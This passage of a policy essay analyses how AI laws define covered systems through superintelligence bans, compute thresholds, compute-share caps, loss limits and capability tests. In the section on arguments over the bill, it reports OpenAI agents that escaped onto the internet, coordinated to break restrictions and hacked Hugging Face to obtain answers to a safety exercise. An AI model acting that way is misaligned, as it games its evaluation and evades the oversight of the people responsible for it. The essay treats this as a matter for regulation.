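The first two readings fit the September 3 summary, and a prosecutor relying on that summary could have brought a case immediately. The introduced text, as reported, fits the last two readings better. Under that text, the performance limb would probably not cover any model yet on the market, although a developer could not be sure.

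The phrase about easy modification adds to the uncertainty. A model might fall outside the ban when its developer releases it but become banned a month later, through no action by the developer, because someone else has found an easy way to improve it.

The danger limb almost certainly covers nothing that exists today. Its weakness is that nobody can safely test whether a system meets it. A court would have to decide, without seeing an attempt, whether a system could overthrow a government.

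The precursor clause would take effect immediately, whatever the main definition means. Reason points out that when the sponsors introduced the bill, they stated that today's models "can circumvent restrictions to hack into computers" and "can automate research to build smarter AI". Both abilities are on the list. Independent evidence supports the second. In November 2026 the evaluation group METR estimated that Anthropic's models were improving on well-specified tasks about twice as fast as they had from March 2024 to October 2025, and that most of the acceleration came from the use of AI in research. Lawyers could argue about whether doubling the pace counts as "greatly" accelerating research, but Reason notes that the bill attaches no such qualifier to "automate".

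Some of the other traits might cover much weaker systems. If a court reads the words literally, a program that bluffs at poker deceives humans. Because the bill bans possession, it could apply to people who have downloaded a model's weights as well as to the company that trained it.

The charter system is supposed to follow the temporary pause, but the most advanced models would probably show at least one precursor trait and so fall under the permanent ban. That would leave the new department with few advanced models to approve. The sponsors' summary says the department would supervise the removal of dangerous capabilities, which could allow some of these models to be approved, but only if developers can remove those capabilities. A model that is good at programming will tend to be useful for AI research too, and removing one ability without damaging the other may be impossible.

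### The arguments over the bill

The sponsors argue that developers are already losing control. *Sanders, Casar to Introduce Legislation to Ban Artificial Superintelligence*, from the office of Sen. Bernie Sanders, describes a July 2026 incident in which more than 1,000 OpenAI agents got onto the internet on their own and coordinated to break the company's restrictions. OpenAI took nearly two weeks to notice. According to Axios' *Bernie Sanders floats ban on superintelligent AI* (2026), the agents were taking part in a safety exercise and hacked the AI company Hugging Face to find the answers to their assignment. The sponsors add that Meta, OpenAI and Anthropic had each promised to stop or delay development if their models advanced faster than their safeguards, and they present the bill as a way to hold the companies to those promises.

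Some employees of AI companies agree. Juan Felipe Cerón Uribe, a safety researcher at OpenAI, argued in a statement reported by Fortune that superintelligence might turn out very well or very badly, and that nobody should take the gamble. Swante Scholz, an engineer at Google DeepMind speaking for himself, said the present course would most likely lead to an existential catastrophe.

These arguments support a ban on superintelligence better than they support this definition of it. The best defense of the precursor clause is that it makes up for the main weakness of a definition by result. If the law applies only once a system can disempower humanity, nobody may be left able to enforce it, so the law has to stop developers earlier. That reasoning is sound, but it works only if the earlier point is still beyond existing technology, and the sponsors chose traits that they themselves say AI already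 has.

Critics have objected to the bill for different reasons. Daniel Castro, president of a technology policy think tank, argued in a statement from ITIF (2026) that banning advances in AI would sacrifice medical breakthroughs, scientific research and lower costs for families. Casar replies in effect that the bill would not pause all AI, and he too hopes for medical breakthroughs. Based on the text as reported, Castro has the stronger argument, because the models most likely to produce a breakthrough are also the most likely to have one of the bill's listed traits. Brendan Steinhauser of the Alliance for Secure AI, an advocacy group, praised the sponsors for taking the danger seriously but wanted "a more measured approach".

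The loose wording matters more because the penalties are criminal. American courts can strike down a criminal law if ordinary people cannot tell what it forbids, and "could lead to" superintelligence does not specify how likely that outcome must be. The need to prove recklessness would protect someone who had no idea of the risk, but it would give less protection to a company about to train a large model, which knows that unexpected abilities may emerge but cannot know which ones. Supporters may welcome this because it would discourage such training altogether, but if that is the aim, a plain ban on the training would be clearer and fairer.

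An earlier Senate bill, S. 2938 of 2025, shows that a loose definition can do less damage when less depends on it. It too defined artificial superintelligence, by long autonomous operation together with superhuman cognitive performance, according to Congress Docket. But it used the term mainly in a Department of Energy testing program that would help Congress judge whether AI systems might reach that level, according to the text on congress.wiki. If officials had misjudged whether a system met the definition, they would have written a mistaken report, and nobody would have gone to prison because a system met it.

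Sanders and Casar could fix much of their bill by moving the precursor traits from the permanent ban to the approval stage. A model that could speed up AI research would then need the department's permission, and only those who went ahead without it would face prison. British drafters did something similar when they licensed embryo research and banned outright only one clearly visible act.

The bill has little chance in the present Congress, and in November 2026 Casar called for a narrower "skinny bill" against recursive self-improvement, which he thought might win some Republican support. He will need to define that term too. Reason reports that the Ban Artificial Superintelligence Act uses it once and never defines it.

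## Triggers based on computing power

Training compute, the number of operations used to train a model, has become the usual trigger in laws on advanced AI. The European Union and California adopted it and avoided most of the trouble over words like "superintelligence". A judge who cannot decide whether a model outperforms people can still find out how many operations its developer used to train it. But in December 2026 Anthropic disclosed that most of the models it released that year fall below California's threshold.

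### Why drafters chose training compute

A developer can calculate its training compute from its own records by multiplying the number of chips by their working speed and the hours they ran. It can also estimate the total in advance, because nobody starts a large training run without first securing the chips. A duty based on compute can therefore begin before there is a model whose abilities can be tested. California's law, for example, covers anyone who has "trained, or initiated the training of" a model above its compute threshold, according to the National Law Review. Under the EU's AI Act, a developer must notify the European Commission within two weeks of learning that a model will cross the EU's threshold.

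A high threshold also exempts small developers. Suppose a chip performs 4 × 10^14 useful operations a second and rents for $2 an hour, which are plausible figures for Nvidia's H100. Reaching 10^26 operations would take about 69 million chip-hours and cost nearly $140 million, so no university laboratory would cross that threshold by accident.

Compute is only a rough guide to danger. Larger training runs have generally produced more capable models, and more capable models can do more harm, but neither relationship is exact. In its comments on the draft of the California policy report that preceded SB 53, LawAI, a legal think tank, argued that a threshold should be clear, measurable, verifiable and correlated with the risk, and that compute meets these criteria best "even if it is imperfect".

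The 10^26 figure comes from an executive order that President Biden signed in October 2023 and President Trump revoked in January 2025. The order required companies to report on models trained with more than 10^26 operations, or more than 10^23 if the data were mainly biological sequences. California and New York adopted the larger figure but not the biological one.

### What each law counts

The AI Act's test is "the cumulative amount of computation used for" a model's training. California's is computing power "greater than 10^26 integer or floating-point operations", as quoted in Orrick's *California’s Transparency in Frontier Artificial Intelligence Act* (2025). New York has had two versions.

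| | EU AI Act | California's SB 53 | New York's RAISE Act, as first signed | New York's RAISE Act, as amended |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Line for the model | More than 10^25 | More than 10^26 | More than 10^26, and over $100 million in compute cost | More than 10^26 |
| Later training | Counts fine-tuning and other work to improve the model before release | Counts fine-tuning, reinforcement learning and other material modifications | No separate rule | Follows California's approach |
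| Distilled models | No separate rule | No separate rule | Covered if the compute cost over $5 million | No separate rule |
| Test for the company | None | Revenue above $500 million, for the heavier duties | Over $5 million in compute on one frontier model and over $100 million in total | Revenue above $500 million, for the heavier duties |
| Effect of crossing the line | A presumption, which the developer can contest | Automatic | Automatic | Automatic |

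EU law presumes that a model above the computing-power threshold has "high-impact capabilities" and therefore poses a systemic risk. Its developer may argue that the model is an exception, and the Commission may designate a model below the threshold as posing a systemic risk. California and New York have neither provision.

Without the rule on later training, a developer could avoid the law by stopping pretraining just below the threshold and adding the rest of the model's ability through reinforcement learning. California also counts the computing used to train an earlier model if the developer builds a new one on top of it. A startup that fine-tunes another company's large model is not a "frontier developer" unless it has itself used, or intends to use, computing above the threshold.

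Distillation, which an alert on JD Supra explains as using a large model or its output to train a smaller one with similar abilities, is harder to deal with. New York's first text covered distilled models if the computing cost more than $5 million. At the chip prices above, that sum buys about 3.6 × 10^24 operations, so the clause covered models trained with less than a twenty-fifth of the computing that the main definition required. The legislature then deleted the clause, along with the $100 million cost test, according to Cooley's *New York’s Frontier AI Law Gets a California Makeover* (2026). Losing the cost test does little harm, because chips get cheaper and a run of 10^26 operations would soon have cost less than $100 million and dropped out of the law. The deletion of the distillation clause matters more, since a company can now train one very large model, keep it in-house, and sell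 smaller models distilled from it that the law does not cover. The AI Act partly deals with this in its recitals (the explanatory notes before the articles), which count computing used to generate synthetic training data.

The revenue tests decide how much a covered developer has to do. In California, only large developers need a safety framework. According to an analysis by the California State Assembly, the amendments to SB 53 include a less stringent transparency report for frontier developers with less than $500 million in revenue. Affiliates' revenue counts, so a small subsidiary of a rich parent company can still count as large. Illinois also sorts developers by size.

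### Working out a model's total

For most language models a short formula gives a good estimate of pretraining compute:

> operations ≈ 6 × parameters × training tokens

The parameters are mainly the model's weights, and tokens are the fragments of words that make up the training text. For each token, each parameter takes part in about two operations (a multiplication and an addition) when the model makes its prediction, and about four more when the training program calculates how to adjust that parameter. For the many recent models that use only a fraction of their parameters on any one token, the formula counts only the active ones.

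Take a model with 200 billion active parameters and 20 trillion tokens of training text:

> 6 × (2 × 10^11) × (2 × 10^13) = 2.4 × 10^25

This is more than double the European threshold and about a quarter of California's. The developer therefore has to assess and reduce systemic risks under European law but has no obligations under California's SB 53 for the same model. SB 53 would cover the model only if the developer trained it on roughly four times as much text or used another 7.6 × 10^25 operations in post-training, about three times the amount used in pretraining.

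An outsider who does not know the number of parameters or tokens has to estimate the number of operations from the hardware, which is much less reliable. Chips usually run about twice as fast on 8-bit numbers as on 16-bit ones, but the laws count operations in both formats equally. Guessing the wrong format therefore puts the estimate off by about a factor of two, in addition to any other errors.

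### How a fixed line goes stale

Developers keep finding ways to get the same ability from less computing. Ho and colleagues, in *A Rosetta Stone for AI Benchmarks* (December 2025), estimated the gain at about sixfold a year. If a dangerous capability takes 10^26 operations to produce today, then at that rate it will take about 1.7 × 10^25 in a year's time. After two years the figure is

> 10^26 ÷ 6² ≈ 2.8 × 10^24

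which is below the European line as well as the Californian one. The capability drops under the European line after about 15 months. That is also the time between Governor Newsom's signature on SB 53 in September 2025 and the day New York's law takes effect. On these figures New York's line will be almost ten times too high on its first day, if the aim was to cover what 10^26 operations could buy when California chose the number.

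These estimates are rough, and the pace may differ between small models and very large ones, but the conclusion does not depend much on the exact rate. At threefold a year, the two-year figure is 1.1 × 10^25, barely above the European threshold and still far below California's.

A fixed threshold can also cover too many models. LawAI warns that after some years regulators may be confident that models just above the threshold pose few risks, or risks that companies can manage, while the law still covers them. The same threshold can miss dangerous models at the same time, because companies use more computing power for harmless models as they buy more chips, and need less of it for dangerous ones as methods improve. LawAI therefore calls updating perhaps the most important element of an AI policy. The drafter must separately decide who should have the power to change the threshold.

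### Anthropic's disclosure

On December 4, 2026, Anthropic's chief science officer, Jared Kaplan, published some of the company's data about training its models in *Measuring model capabilities for pacing the frontier* (Kaplan, 2026). He was replying to a proposal from OpenAI's chief scientist to pace development by pretraining loss, a measure of how well a model predicts text. The compute figure matters most for existing law. *Anthropic compares Claude training with OpenAI's* (Radar Digital, 2026) reports that most of the Claude models released in 2026, including some that set new performance records, took less than 10^26 operations to train. *backslashN's Shortform* (backslashN, 2026), a post on the forum LessWrong, quotes Kaplan as saying that many used "considerably less" and relays a clarification that the total includes post-training, which matters because California counts it too.

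Under California's SB 53, a model trained with less computing power than the law's threshold is not a frontier model, however capable it is. Most of the Claude models Anthropic released in the law's first year fell below that threshold, so the law did not require Anthropic to publish reports on them, apply its safety framework to them, include them in its summaries of risk from internal use, or tell the state about critical incidents involving them.

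Anthropic probably remains a frontier developer, since training one model above the threshold of 10^26 operations is enough. Vladimir Nesov, a commenter on the LessWrong post, thinks the company's largest models, Mythos and Fable, exceeded the threshold and that several versions of the smaller Opus did not. If so, SB 53 covers the company and its largest models but does not cover much of what it sells. A rival that built equally capable models without exceeding the threshold would have no duties under the act, whatever its revenue. New York's law will work the same way because it uses the same threshold.

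The European position is better. The presumption covers any of these models trained with between 10^25 and 10^26 operations, and the Commission can designate a model trained with fewer. Kaplan's statement does not show how many models are in that range, but a model would have to use less than a tenth of California's figure to fall below both thresholds.

Before treating a model as exempt, a regulator would still need to ask how it was trained. If Anthropic built it by continuing to train an earlier model, California also counts the earlier computing. If it was trained on a larger model's outputs, the state laws don't specify whether any of the larger model's computing counts, while Europe's recitals suggest that some of it does. Depending on the answers, one model could have two or three different computing totals for legal purposes.

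The disclosure also weakens the claim that outsiders can verify compute. Kaplan wrote that public estimates for Claude models have typically been too high. Nesov had estimated that the initial training of the Opus 4 models took about 3 × 10^26 operations, and now thinks some of them took less than a third of that. People who follow the subject closely therefore had good reason to believe California's law covered models that it did not, and they learned otherwise only because Anthropic chose to publish.

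Even a model above the compute threshold triggers only some duties, because each duty has its own condition. When OpenAI's agents hacked Hugging Face, California said the incident did not meet SB 53's reporting threshold (Pho, 2026, *California’s first AI safety law didn’t cover the first rogue AI hacks*). Legislators had earlier narrowed some categories of reportable incident to those that actually cause harm, and a lower compute threshold would not have changed that requirement.

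### A filter or a measure of risk

*Training Compute Thresholds* (2024), by Lennart Heim and Leonie Koessler, defended compute thresholds as an initial filter. Compute is easy to count, hard to reduce without making a model less capable, and known early, so a regulator can use it to pick out the models that deserve a closer look. Heim and Koessler wanted evaluations of the model, not compute alone, to determine which safeguards a developer must adopt.

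Sara Hooker, who then led the research laboratory of the AI company Cohere, replied in effect that the filter would not work. *On the Limits of Compute Thresholds as a Governance Strategy* argued that the relationship between compute and risk is uncertain and changes quickly, and that governments had chosen their numbers with little justification. One of Hooker's examples was Falcon 180B, a model released in September 2023, which Llama 3 8B outperformed the following April. Falcon has more than twenty times as many parameters as Llama, but training it took only about five times as much compute, because Llama's developers used much more text. Even a fivefold gain in seven months is fast enough to make a fixed threshold outdated.

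The 2026 figures support Hooker's position on fixed thresholds. An initial filter can catch harmless models, since closer review will clear them, but it must not miss dangerous ones, because the models it misses get no further review. California's threshold has begun to miss models that advance the frontier. California also relies on its threshold more than Heim and Koessler intended, because the statute has no second check. Europe's rules are closer to their advice, with a lower threshold, a chance for developers to object, and a way to include models that fall below it.

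Heim and Koessler can fairly answer that compute still matters a lot. Kaplan calls it perhaps the most important resource for AI research, and if Nesov is right, the strongest models still need more than 10^26 operations. Nesov guesses that Fable 5 took about 3 × 10^26. But if compute efficiency improves sixfold a year, a developer could match Fable 5 with 10^26 operations after about seven months.

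Lowering the threshold gives a regulator more models to oversee. In *Trends in Frontier AI Model Count*, Kumar and Manning (2025) forecast that 103 to 306 models will exceed 10^25 operations by the end of 2028, and that 45 to 148 will exceed 10^26 (both 90 percent ranges). An agency could read 300 safety reports, but it could hardly test 300 models thoroughly. The forecasts may be too high because they rest on public estimates of training compute, and Kaplan says those for Claude have been too high. Kumar and Manning also expect the number of new models above each threshold to grow every year, so a regulator's workload would keep rising even if the law never changed.

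The paper also considers a relative threshold, which would cover every model within a factor of ten of the largest training run so far. The number of models covered would hold steady at 14 to 16 a year. This threshold suits a legislature concerned about the newest models, but not one concerned about bioweapons, because a model that can help someone make a pathogen remains dangerous after a competitor trains a larger one. As training runs grew, the law would stop covering that model just as more people became able to copy it. Applying the threshold also requires knowing the size of the largest run.

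To track a fixed level of danger, an absolute compute threshold would have to fall about sixfold a year. After two years it would be 2.8 × 10^24 operations, which would cost about $4 million at the chip prices used earlier, an amount many startups and some universities could afford. The threshold would then no longer exempt small developers, and the legislature would have to choose between regulating them and letting them build the capability without regulation.

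### Thresholds on the company

One alternative is to regulate companies by their size and cover all their advanced models, including those that use little computing. In its *Advanced AI Framework*, Anthropic (2026) proposed combining a size test with a computing threshold. A developer would be covered if it trains models with more than 10^25 operations and either earns more than $500 million a year from AI or spends more than $1 billion a year on AI research and development. The Next Web's *Anthropic wants governments to have the power to block dangerous AI deployments* estimates that this would cover Anthropic, OpenAI, Google DeepMind, xAI and possibly Meta. The proposed computing threshold is a tenth of California's. Six months after the proposal, the public learned how many Claude models fall between the two thresholds. Anthropic also suggested that a capability threshold might become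 necessary as dangerous models get cheaper to train.

The spending test is a useful addition to SB 53's revenue test. A laboratory with billions of dollars from investors but no revenue could train a very powerful model while facing only California's lighter duties. A proposed ballot initiative filed with the state, the California Attorney General's *California AI Accountability and Worker Protection Act*, goes further, listing a valuation above $10 billion, more than $1 billion in capital raised for AI, and more than 500 employees working on AI, along with spending, revenue and the 10^26 operations threshold.

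Thresholds based on a company's finances, such as its revenue, are harder to game than computing thresholds for each model. A developer can stop a training run at 9.9 × 10^25 operations to stay below a threshold of 10^26, but it will not give up half its revenue to avoid writing a safety report. Accountants already check the financial figures, and a regulator does not need to know how the company trained its models.

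But these tests cover only companies that are already large. Anthropic spent nearly $10 billion on computing and infrastructure in the third quarter of 2026, according to Josh You's *Anthropic's compute spending is increasing by 4x per year* (Epoch AI). It spent $433 million in all of 2023, so it might well have fallen short of the $1 billion test then, although it was already one of the leading developers. If a dangerous capability costs $4 million to reproduce two years after it first appears, many of the people who reproduce it will work for companies far below any of these figures. SB 53's findings, quoted in ETO AGORA's *California SB 53* (2025), name "foundation models developed by smaller companies" as a possible future danger.

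Company tests therefore work best for duties that concern how an organization behaves, such as protecting whistleblowers, securing weights against theft or reporting on internal use. They are a poor substitute for examining the model when the danger lies in a particular model, whoever has it.

### Limits on the share of compute

Some newer proposals would limit how a company uses its computing power as a whole. They target recursive self-improvement, which per-model thresholds handle badly. A company may achieve it through thousands of small experiments, many run by AI agents, without any one experiment coming near 10^26 operations.

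California has moved furthest. In November 2026, a report for the governor recommended giving the state the power to cap the development and use of recursive self-improvement (Governor of California, *Governor Newsom’s nation-leading AI safety framework is getting even stronger*, 2026). A bill that Attorney General Rob Bonta and State Senator Josh Becker introduced in December, the Keeping Human Control of AI Act, would cap the fraction of their computing power that the five fastest-moving laboratories may devote to recursive self-improvement (Focal News, *California Bill Would Cap Computing Power for Self-Improving AI*, 2026). The laboratories would file monthly safety reports for independent verification, and the state's emergency services office would adjust the caps every quarter.

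Such a cap works only if someone can tell what a company's chips are doing. Dean and Larsen (2026), in *Pacing AI via Compute Reallocation*, describe a way to find out:

1. The company logs every job on its chips, with the hours used, the person or program that started it, and the model, code or data involved.
2. It converts the hours on different chips into a common unit and sorts the jobs into those that advance capabilities and those that do not.
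3. It publishes the totals, perhaps every two weeks, with descriptions of about 30 randomly chosen projects from the second group.
4. An outside auditor checks the result.

In one example, a company with no limit puts 66 percent of its computing power into capabilities, with 64 percentage points going to research and 2 to customer use that feeds back into training. Under a limit, the capabilities share falls to 20 percent, and serving customers takes up 51 percent.

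Dean and Larsen admit that the basic method is not robust enough to verify a slowdown, because a company under pressure would look for ways around it, such as renting computing elsewhere or labeling capability research as something else. They argue that additional auditing measures could hold the error to about 6 percent even if the company is trying to cheat. That figure is an estimate, and nobody has yet run the system against a real adversary. If it means 6 percent of all the company's computing, then at Anthropic's recent rate of spending, close to $40 billion a year, the auditors could miss about $2.4 billion worth a year. At the chip prices used above, that would pay for 17 training runs of 10^26 operations.

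A cap on the share also does not limit the total. By You's estimate, Anthropic's spending on computing increases fourfold a year. If a law cut the company's capability research from 66 percent of its computing to 20 percent, and the total kept growing at that rate, capability research would return to its previous level in about ten months. The quarterly adjustments in the California bill could prevent this, but only if the office keeps lowering the cap. A limit on the absolute amount of research computing would hold without adjustment, although better methods would still let the company get more from the same computing each year.

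Publishing the figures is easier than capping them and could start sooner. Anthropic's *Measurements for understanding the pace of AI development inside frontier labs* proposes that companies report how they allocate their computing, and includes a snapshot of its own. Dean and Larsen suggest putting the disclosures in the safety frameworks that SB 53 already requires, then moving them as soon as possible to a channel with real liability, such as a company's financial statements.

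The sorting in the second step will cause the most argument. Dean and Larsen count a job as capability work if it has any positive effect on capabilities, even if it also improves safety, and they concede that a crisp definition is hard to give. A company will say that its new method for finding errors in a model's reasoning is safety research. The auditor will have to judge whether the same method would make the next model better at AI research, and cannot tell that from the hours in the log.

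## Triggers based on what a system can do

A capability trigger can cover a dangerous model however little computing went into it. But an auditor who knows exactly how long a company's chips ran may still not know what the resulting model can do, so someone has to measure the ability itself. The legislature has to decide whose measurement counts and what happens when the result is unclear.

### The European test

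The EU's AI Act presumes that a model above its compute threshold has "high-impact capabilities", but Article 3 defines these without a number, as capabilities that match or exceed those recorded in the most advanced general-purpose models. This standard rises whenever a developer releases a more capable model, so the legislature doesn't have to update it, but a model can also stop meeting it without becoming any safer. A model that could help a novice make a pathogen might qualify in the year of its release and fall well short of the most advanced models two years later. Because the definition relies on "recorded" capabilities, it also misses any that nobody has tested for.

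The Act's training-compute presumption covers part of this gap, since that line stays put until someone amends it. Article 52 then sets out the steps:

1. In its two-week notice to the Commission, the developer may argue that the model's particular characteristics make it an exception.
2. The Commission accepts the argument or, if it finds the evidence too thin, rejects it and keeps the model under the Act's extra duties.
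3. The Commission can also designate a model that no developer has notified, on its own initiative or after an alert from a panel of independent scientists.
4. Six months after a designation, the developer may ask for a reassessment, but only with new, detailed and objective reasons. If the Commission keeps the designation, the developer waits another six months before asking again.

Annex XIII lists seven criteria for designation. Three describe how the developer made the model: its number of parameters, the quality or size of its training data, and the computation used to train it. Another concerns the model's types of input and output, such as text, images or biological sequences. Two concern the model's reach, which the Act presumes to be high once 10,000 registered business users in the EU have access. Only the remaining criterion directly addresses ability, through benchmarks and evaluations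 that include how many tasks the model can do without more training, how autonomously it works and which tools it can use.

The annex gives no minimum scores or weights, so the Commission can designate a small model that is exceptionally good at biology, but a developer cannot work out in advance whether its own model will qualify. This vagueness is easier to accept here than in the Ban Artificial Superintelligence Act, because a designated developer learns its status from a reasoned decision that it can challenge in court, and it does not risk a prison sentence for misjudging that status.

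### Counting qubits

The US Commerce Department drew a much sharper line in September 2024, when it began to require licenses for exporting certain quantum computers. These machines store information in qubits, which can combine in ways that ordinary bits cannot, and a large and reliable enough one could break much of today's encryption. Qubits are delicate, and operations on them often fail. The rule therefore combines the number of working qubits with the error rate of a basic operation on two of them:

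| Working qubits | Exporter needs a license if the error rate is no higher than |
|---|---|
| 34 to 99 | 0.01% |
| 100 to 199 | 0.1% |
| 200 to 349 | 0.2% |
| 350 to 499 | 0.3% |
| 500 to 699 | 0.4% |
| 700 to 1,099 | 0.5% |
| 1,100 to 1,999 | 0.6% |
| 2,000 or more | Any error rate |

Most of the machines in the table did not yet exist. Google's Willow chip, announced three months later, had 105 qubits but an error rate of about 0.3 percent, three times the limit for its size. The department could still avoid words like "powerful" or "advanced" in the rule, because a laboratory can count qubits and measure their errors by standard methods before anyone runs a dangerous program. Several allies, including Britain, France and Canada, adopted nearly the same numbers.

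Even a threshold this clear can produce odd results. Quantinuum's Helios machine, announced in November 2025, has 98 qubits and an error rate of about 0.08 percent. That error rate is too high for the first row of the table, so the threshold does not cover Helios. It would cover a machine with the same error rate and two more qubits.

The numbers can also become outdated, as compute thresholds do. In 2019 Craig Gidney and Martin Ekerå estimated that breaking a common form of encryption would take 20 million qubits. In 2025 Gidney cut the estimate to under a million by improving the method, without assuming better hardware.

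Nothing as good as this table exists for AI. A developer can count a model's parameters as a physicist counts qubits, but has no second number, like the error rate, with which to predict fairly from the count what the model will do. The model's abilities vary from task to task and depend on the tools and time a user gives it. OpenAI has now proposed a candidate for this second number.

### A limit on pretraining loss

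In *Perplexity and Intelligence* (November 2026), OpenAI's chief scientist, Jakub Pachocki, argued that developers should compare their models by pretraining loss and base shared safety standards on it. As Kaplan summarizes the proposal, each company would adopt "common limits" based on loss and other measurements, and promise not to cross a limit until its ability to understand and monitor AI had reached a stated milestone.

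*Pre-training is (still) not plateauing* (Raschka, 2026) explains how to calculate a model's cross-entropy loss on a test text. For each token, the model assigns a probability to that token given the text before it, such as "chocolate" after "I really like". The loss is the average of the negative natural logarithms of these probabilities, and a lower loss means better prediction.

*OpenAI publishes Perplexity and Intelligence post* (overfeed.news, 2026) reports that OpenAI's GPT-3.5 scored about 0.99, GPT-4 about 0.91, and a recent model that produced groundbreaking mathematics about 0.76. These scores mean that the models typically gave the right token a probability of 37, 40 and 47 percent, respectively. OpenAI expects further transformative abilities at scores between 0.70 and 0.68, where that probability is about 50 percent.

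Loss has an advantage over compute as a legal trigger. If a developer finds a way to train an equally good model with a sixth of the compute, the loss does not change, so the model stays on the same side of a loss threshold. Kaplan, who criticizes the proposal, agrees that researchers can use loss to forecast how strong a model will be after pretraining. A regulator could therefore act before the model had acquired most of its practical skills.

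Kaplan's main objection is that loss does not measure what happens later, during reinforcement learning. *Anthropic Publishes Claude's Loss Curve* (Faisal, 2026) reports the figures behind this objection. The scores come from Anthropic's version of the Epoch Capabilities Index, which combines results from many benchmarks on one scale.

| Model | Pretraining loss | Capability score |
|---|---|---|
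| Claude 3.5 Sonnet | Nearly the same for all three Sonnets | 130 |
| Claude 3.6 Sonnet | Nearly the same for all three Sonnets | 133 |
| Claude 3.7 Sonnet | Nearly the same for all three Sonnets | 140 |
| GPT-4o | About 0.904 | 127 |
| o1 | About 0.904 | 142.5 |
| o3 | About 0.902 | 149 |
| GPT-4.5 | About 0.876 | 137 |

Between GPT-4o and o3, the score rose by 22 points while the loss barely changed. A loss limit of 0.89 would have stopped GPT-4.5 but allowed o3, the more capable model. Kaplan writes that loss gives "a lower bound on model capabilities but not an upper bound". Kaplan also warns that developers could shift the loss by changing how they train or how they format the test. A limit, Kaplan adds, would push them toward smaller pretrained models with heavier reinforcement learning, which may be less safe.

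The legal scholar Nicholas Caputo warned of much the same problem in *Governing AI Beyond the Pretraining Frontier* (2025). He thought that pretraining might be stalling and that laws based on its growth would miss models that improve by reasoning for longer. Pretraining did not stall, at least at OpenAI, but his legal point was right. Don't Worry About the Vase's *OpenAI Shares Perplexity As Measure of Intelligence* (2026) points out that OpenAI's pretraining scores barely changed between GPT-4 and GPT-5.2, almost three years later. A loss limit written into law in 2023 could have gone untriggered while reasoning models arrived.

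The loss then began to fall about seven times as fast. In an analysis for METR, *Interpreting a recent acceleration in pretraining loss*, Cotra and Denain (2026) fitted two straight lines to OpenAI's data on 13 models tested on text from the company's own codebase. The loss fell by about 0.022 a year until February 2026 and has fallen by about 0.156 a year since. At the faster rate, a developer would get from 0.76 to 0.70 in under five months, compared with nearly three years at the slower one.

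The pseudonymous commenter gw, in *gw's Shortform* (2026), offers a more mundane explanation that drafters should take seriously. OpenAI had failed to scale up pretraining for two years, and when it solved the problem, two years of accumulated research took effect at once. If so, the pace should drop again once the company has used up the backlog. The indices from Epoch AI and METR show no such break. To explain this, METR's researchers offer only a hypothesis, that models differ in how well they use additional output, in a note reported in Techkoll's *METR föreslår förklaring till glappet mellan Open AI:s perplexitet och kapacitetsmåtten* (2026).

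A legislature would also need a common test. Each company measures loss on its own text and in its own units, so at present only the shapes of the loss curves can be compared. A regulator could standardize the units by scoring models per character instead of per token. It would have to keep the test text secret so that developers couldn't train on it, so it would need to run the test itself or send someone into the company to run it.

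With those repairs, a loss that crosses the threshold would be good evidence that a model deserves scrutiny, but no one should be exempt just because their model's loss stays on the safe side.

### Choosing an index

Kaplan would replace the single limit with several measures: a capability index taken after all training, direct tests of whether a model can evade safety monitors, and an estimate of how much AI is speeding up AI research. An index deals with the o3 problem because it scores the finished model, but it has a margin of error large enough to matter in court. Epoch AI gives Google's Gemini 3 Pro a score of 154.0 on its public index, with a range from 151.5 to 158.4. If a statute set the line at 155, an honest expert could place the model on either side of it. The range is nearly seven points wide, while only ten points separate the first and last of the three Sonnets.

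Different indices can also disagree about whether AI progress is accelerating. When Epoch AI checked whether progress had sped up with the arrival of reasoning models, one of its four measures showed no acceleration. That measure allowed models only five attempts to submit working code and no outside tools, conditions that recent training had not targeted. A legislature relying on that measure would have seen no acceleration, while one using any of the other three would have seen it.

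An index built from existing benchmarks also becomes less useful as models approach full marks. Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues (2026) report in *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* that the abilities most relevant to AI research are getting harder to measure. A statute should therefore name the ability and let a technical body choose and replace the tests, with a rule for converting old scores into new ones. Otherwise a company could argue that the legal threshold stopped applying when the benchmark became obsolete.

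### The budget for the test

The same model can fall above or below a capability threshold depending on how much computing the examiner lets it use. In *More compute, more capability*, researchers at the UK's AI Security Institute (AISI) report the results of giving models different budgets for each task. They measured the budgets in tokens, counting everything the model read and wrote as it worked.

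AISI estimated each model's 80 percent time horizon for cyberattack tasks, which is the length of task, in hours of skilled human work, that the model has an 80 percent chance of completing. The horizon at the frontier was roughly two hours with 2.5 million tokens per task and 14 hours with 50 million. If a statute required a license for any model that could complete hacking tasks that take an expert ten hours, a developer who tested a frontier model with the smaller budget would truthfully report that it was well below the threshold.

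A low token budget limits models most on long tasks, because the number of tokens a model needs rises with the time a person would take. One of AISI's simulated networks would take a human expert about 20 hours to break into, and no model managed it with fewer than 30 million tokens. AISI roughly estimates that an agent needs millions of tokens for an hour of human work and billions for a week. The abilities that legislators worry about most, such as running a research project alone, therefore require the most tokens to test.

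The effect is growing because newer models make better use of a large budget. AISI found that the trend in time horizons over the past year was about 60 percent steeper at 50 million tokens than at 2.5 million. A fixed test budget would make the law less sensitive with each generation of models, even if the threshold stayed the same.

More computing does not improve results on every test. On a benchmark of health questions, every model stopped improving within its usual computing budget. AISI is using that kind of plateau to find the smallest budget that gives an informative answer. A drafter can apply the same idea by requiring testing to continue until extra computing no longer improves the score, or until the examiner has used at least as much computing as a serious attacker could. If the score is still rising when the budget runs out, the examiner should report it as a minimum estimate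 of what the system can do.

### Anthropic's own threshold

The hardest question about a capability trigger is who decides whether a system has met it. Anthropic faced this question in autumn 2026 under the automated research threshold in its own safety framework, the Responsible Scaling Policy. *Derived from Lagging Indicators* (Zinner, 2026) describes two ways to meet that threshold. The first is that one model could replace all of Anthropic's research scientists and engineers at a competitive cost. The second is that Anthropic observes or expects a doubling in the pace of progress, defined as two years' worth of improvement in one year. The doubling counts only if AI plausibly accounts for a substantial part of it and the trend seems likely to bring still greater acceleration.

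Anthropic described its position in several ways within four months. *Twice as Fast, Mostly Redacted* (Brinsa, 2026) is the source for the private August wording, and Zinner is the source for the later statements.

| Date in 2026 | Document | Anthropic's position |
|---|---|---|
| August | Public risk report | Research is much faster, "but not yet by a factor of 2" |
| August | Private version of the report | The best estimate is just under 2, but exceeding 2 "seems plausible" |
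| November 2 | Amended prospectus for investors | The company "may imminently meet" the threshold |
| November 9 | System card for Claude Mythos 5.2 | This model has not met it, "though this assessment is uncertain" |
| November 10 | Second amendment to the prospectus | The company has met it, based on expected future models and its overall rate of progress |

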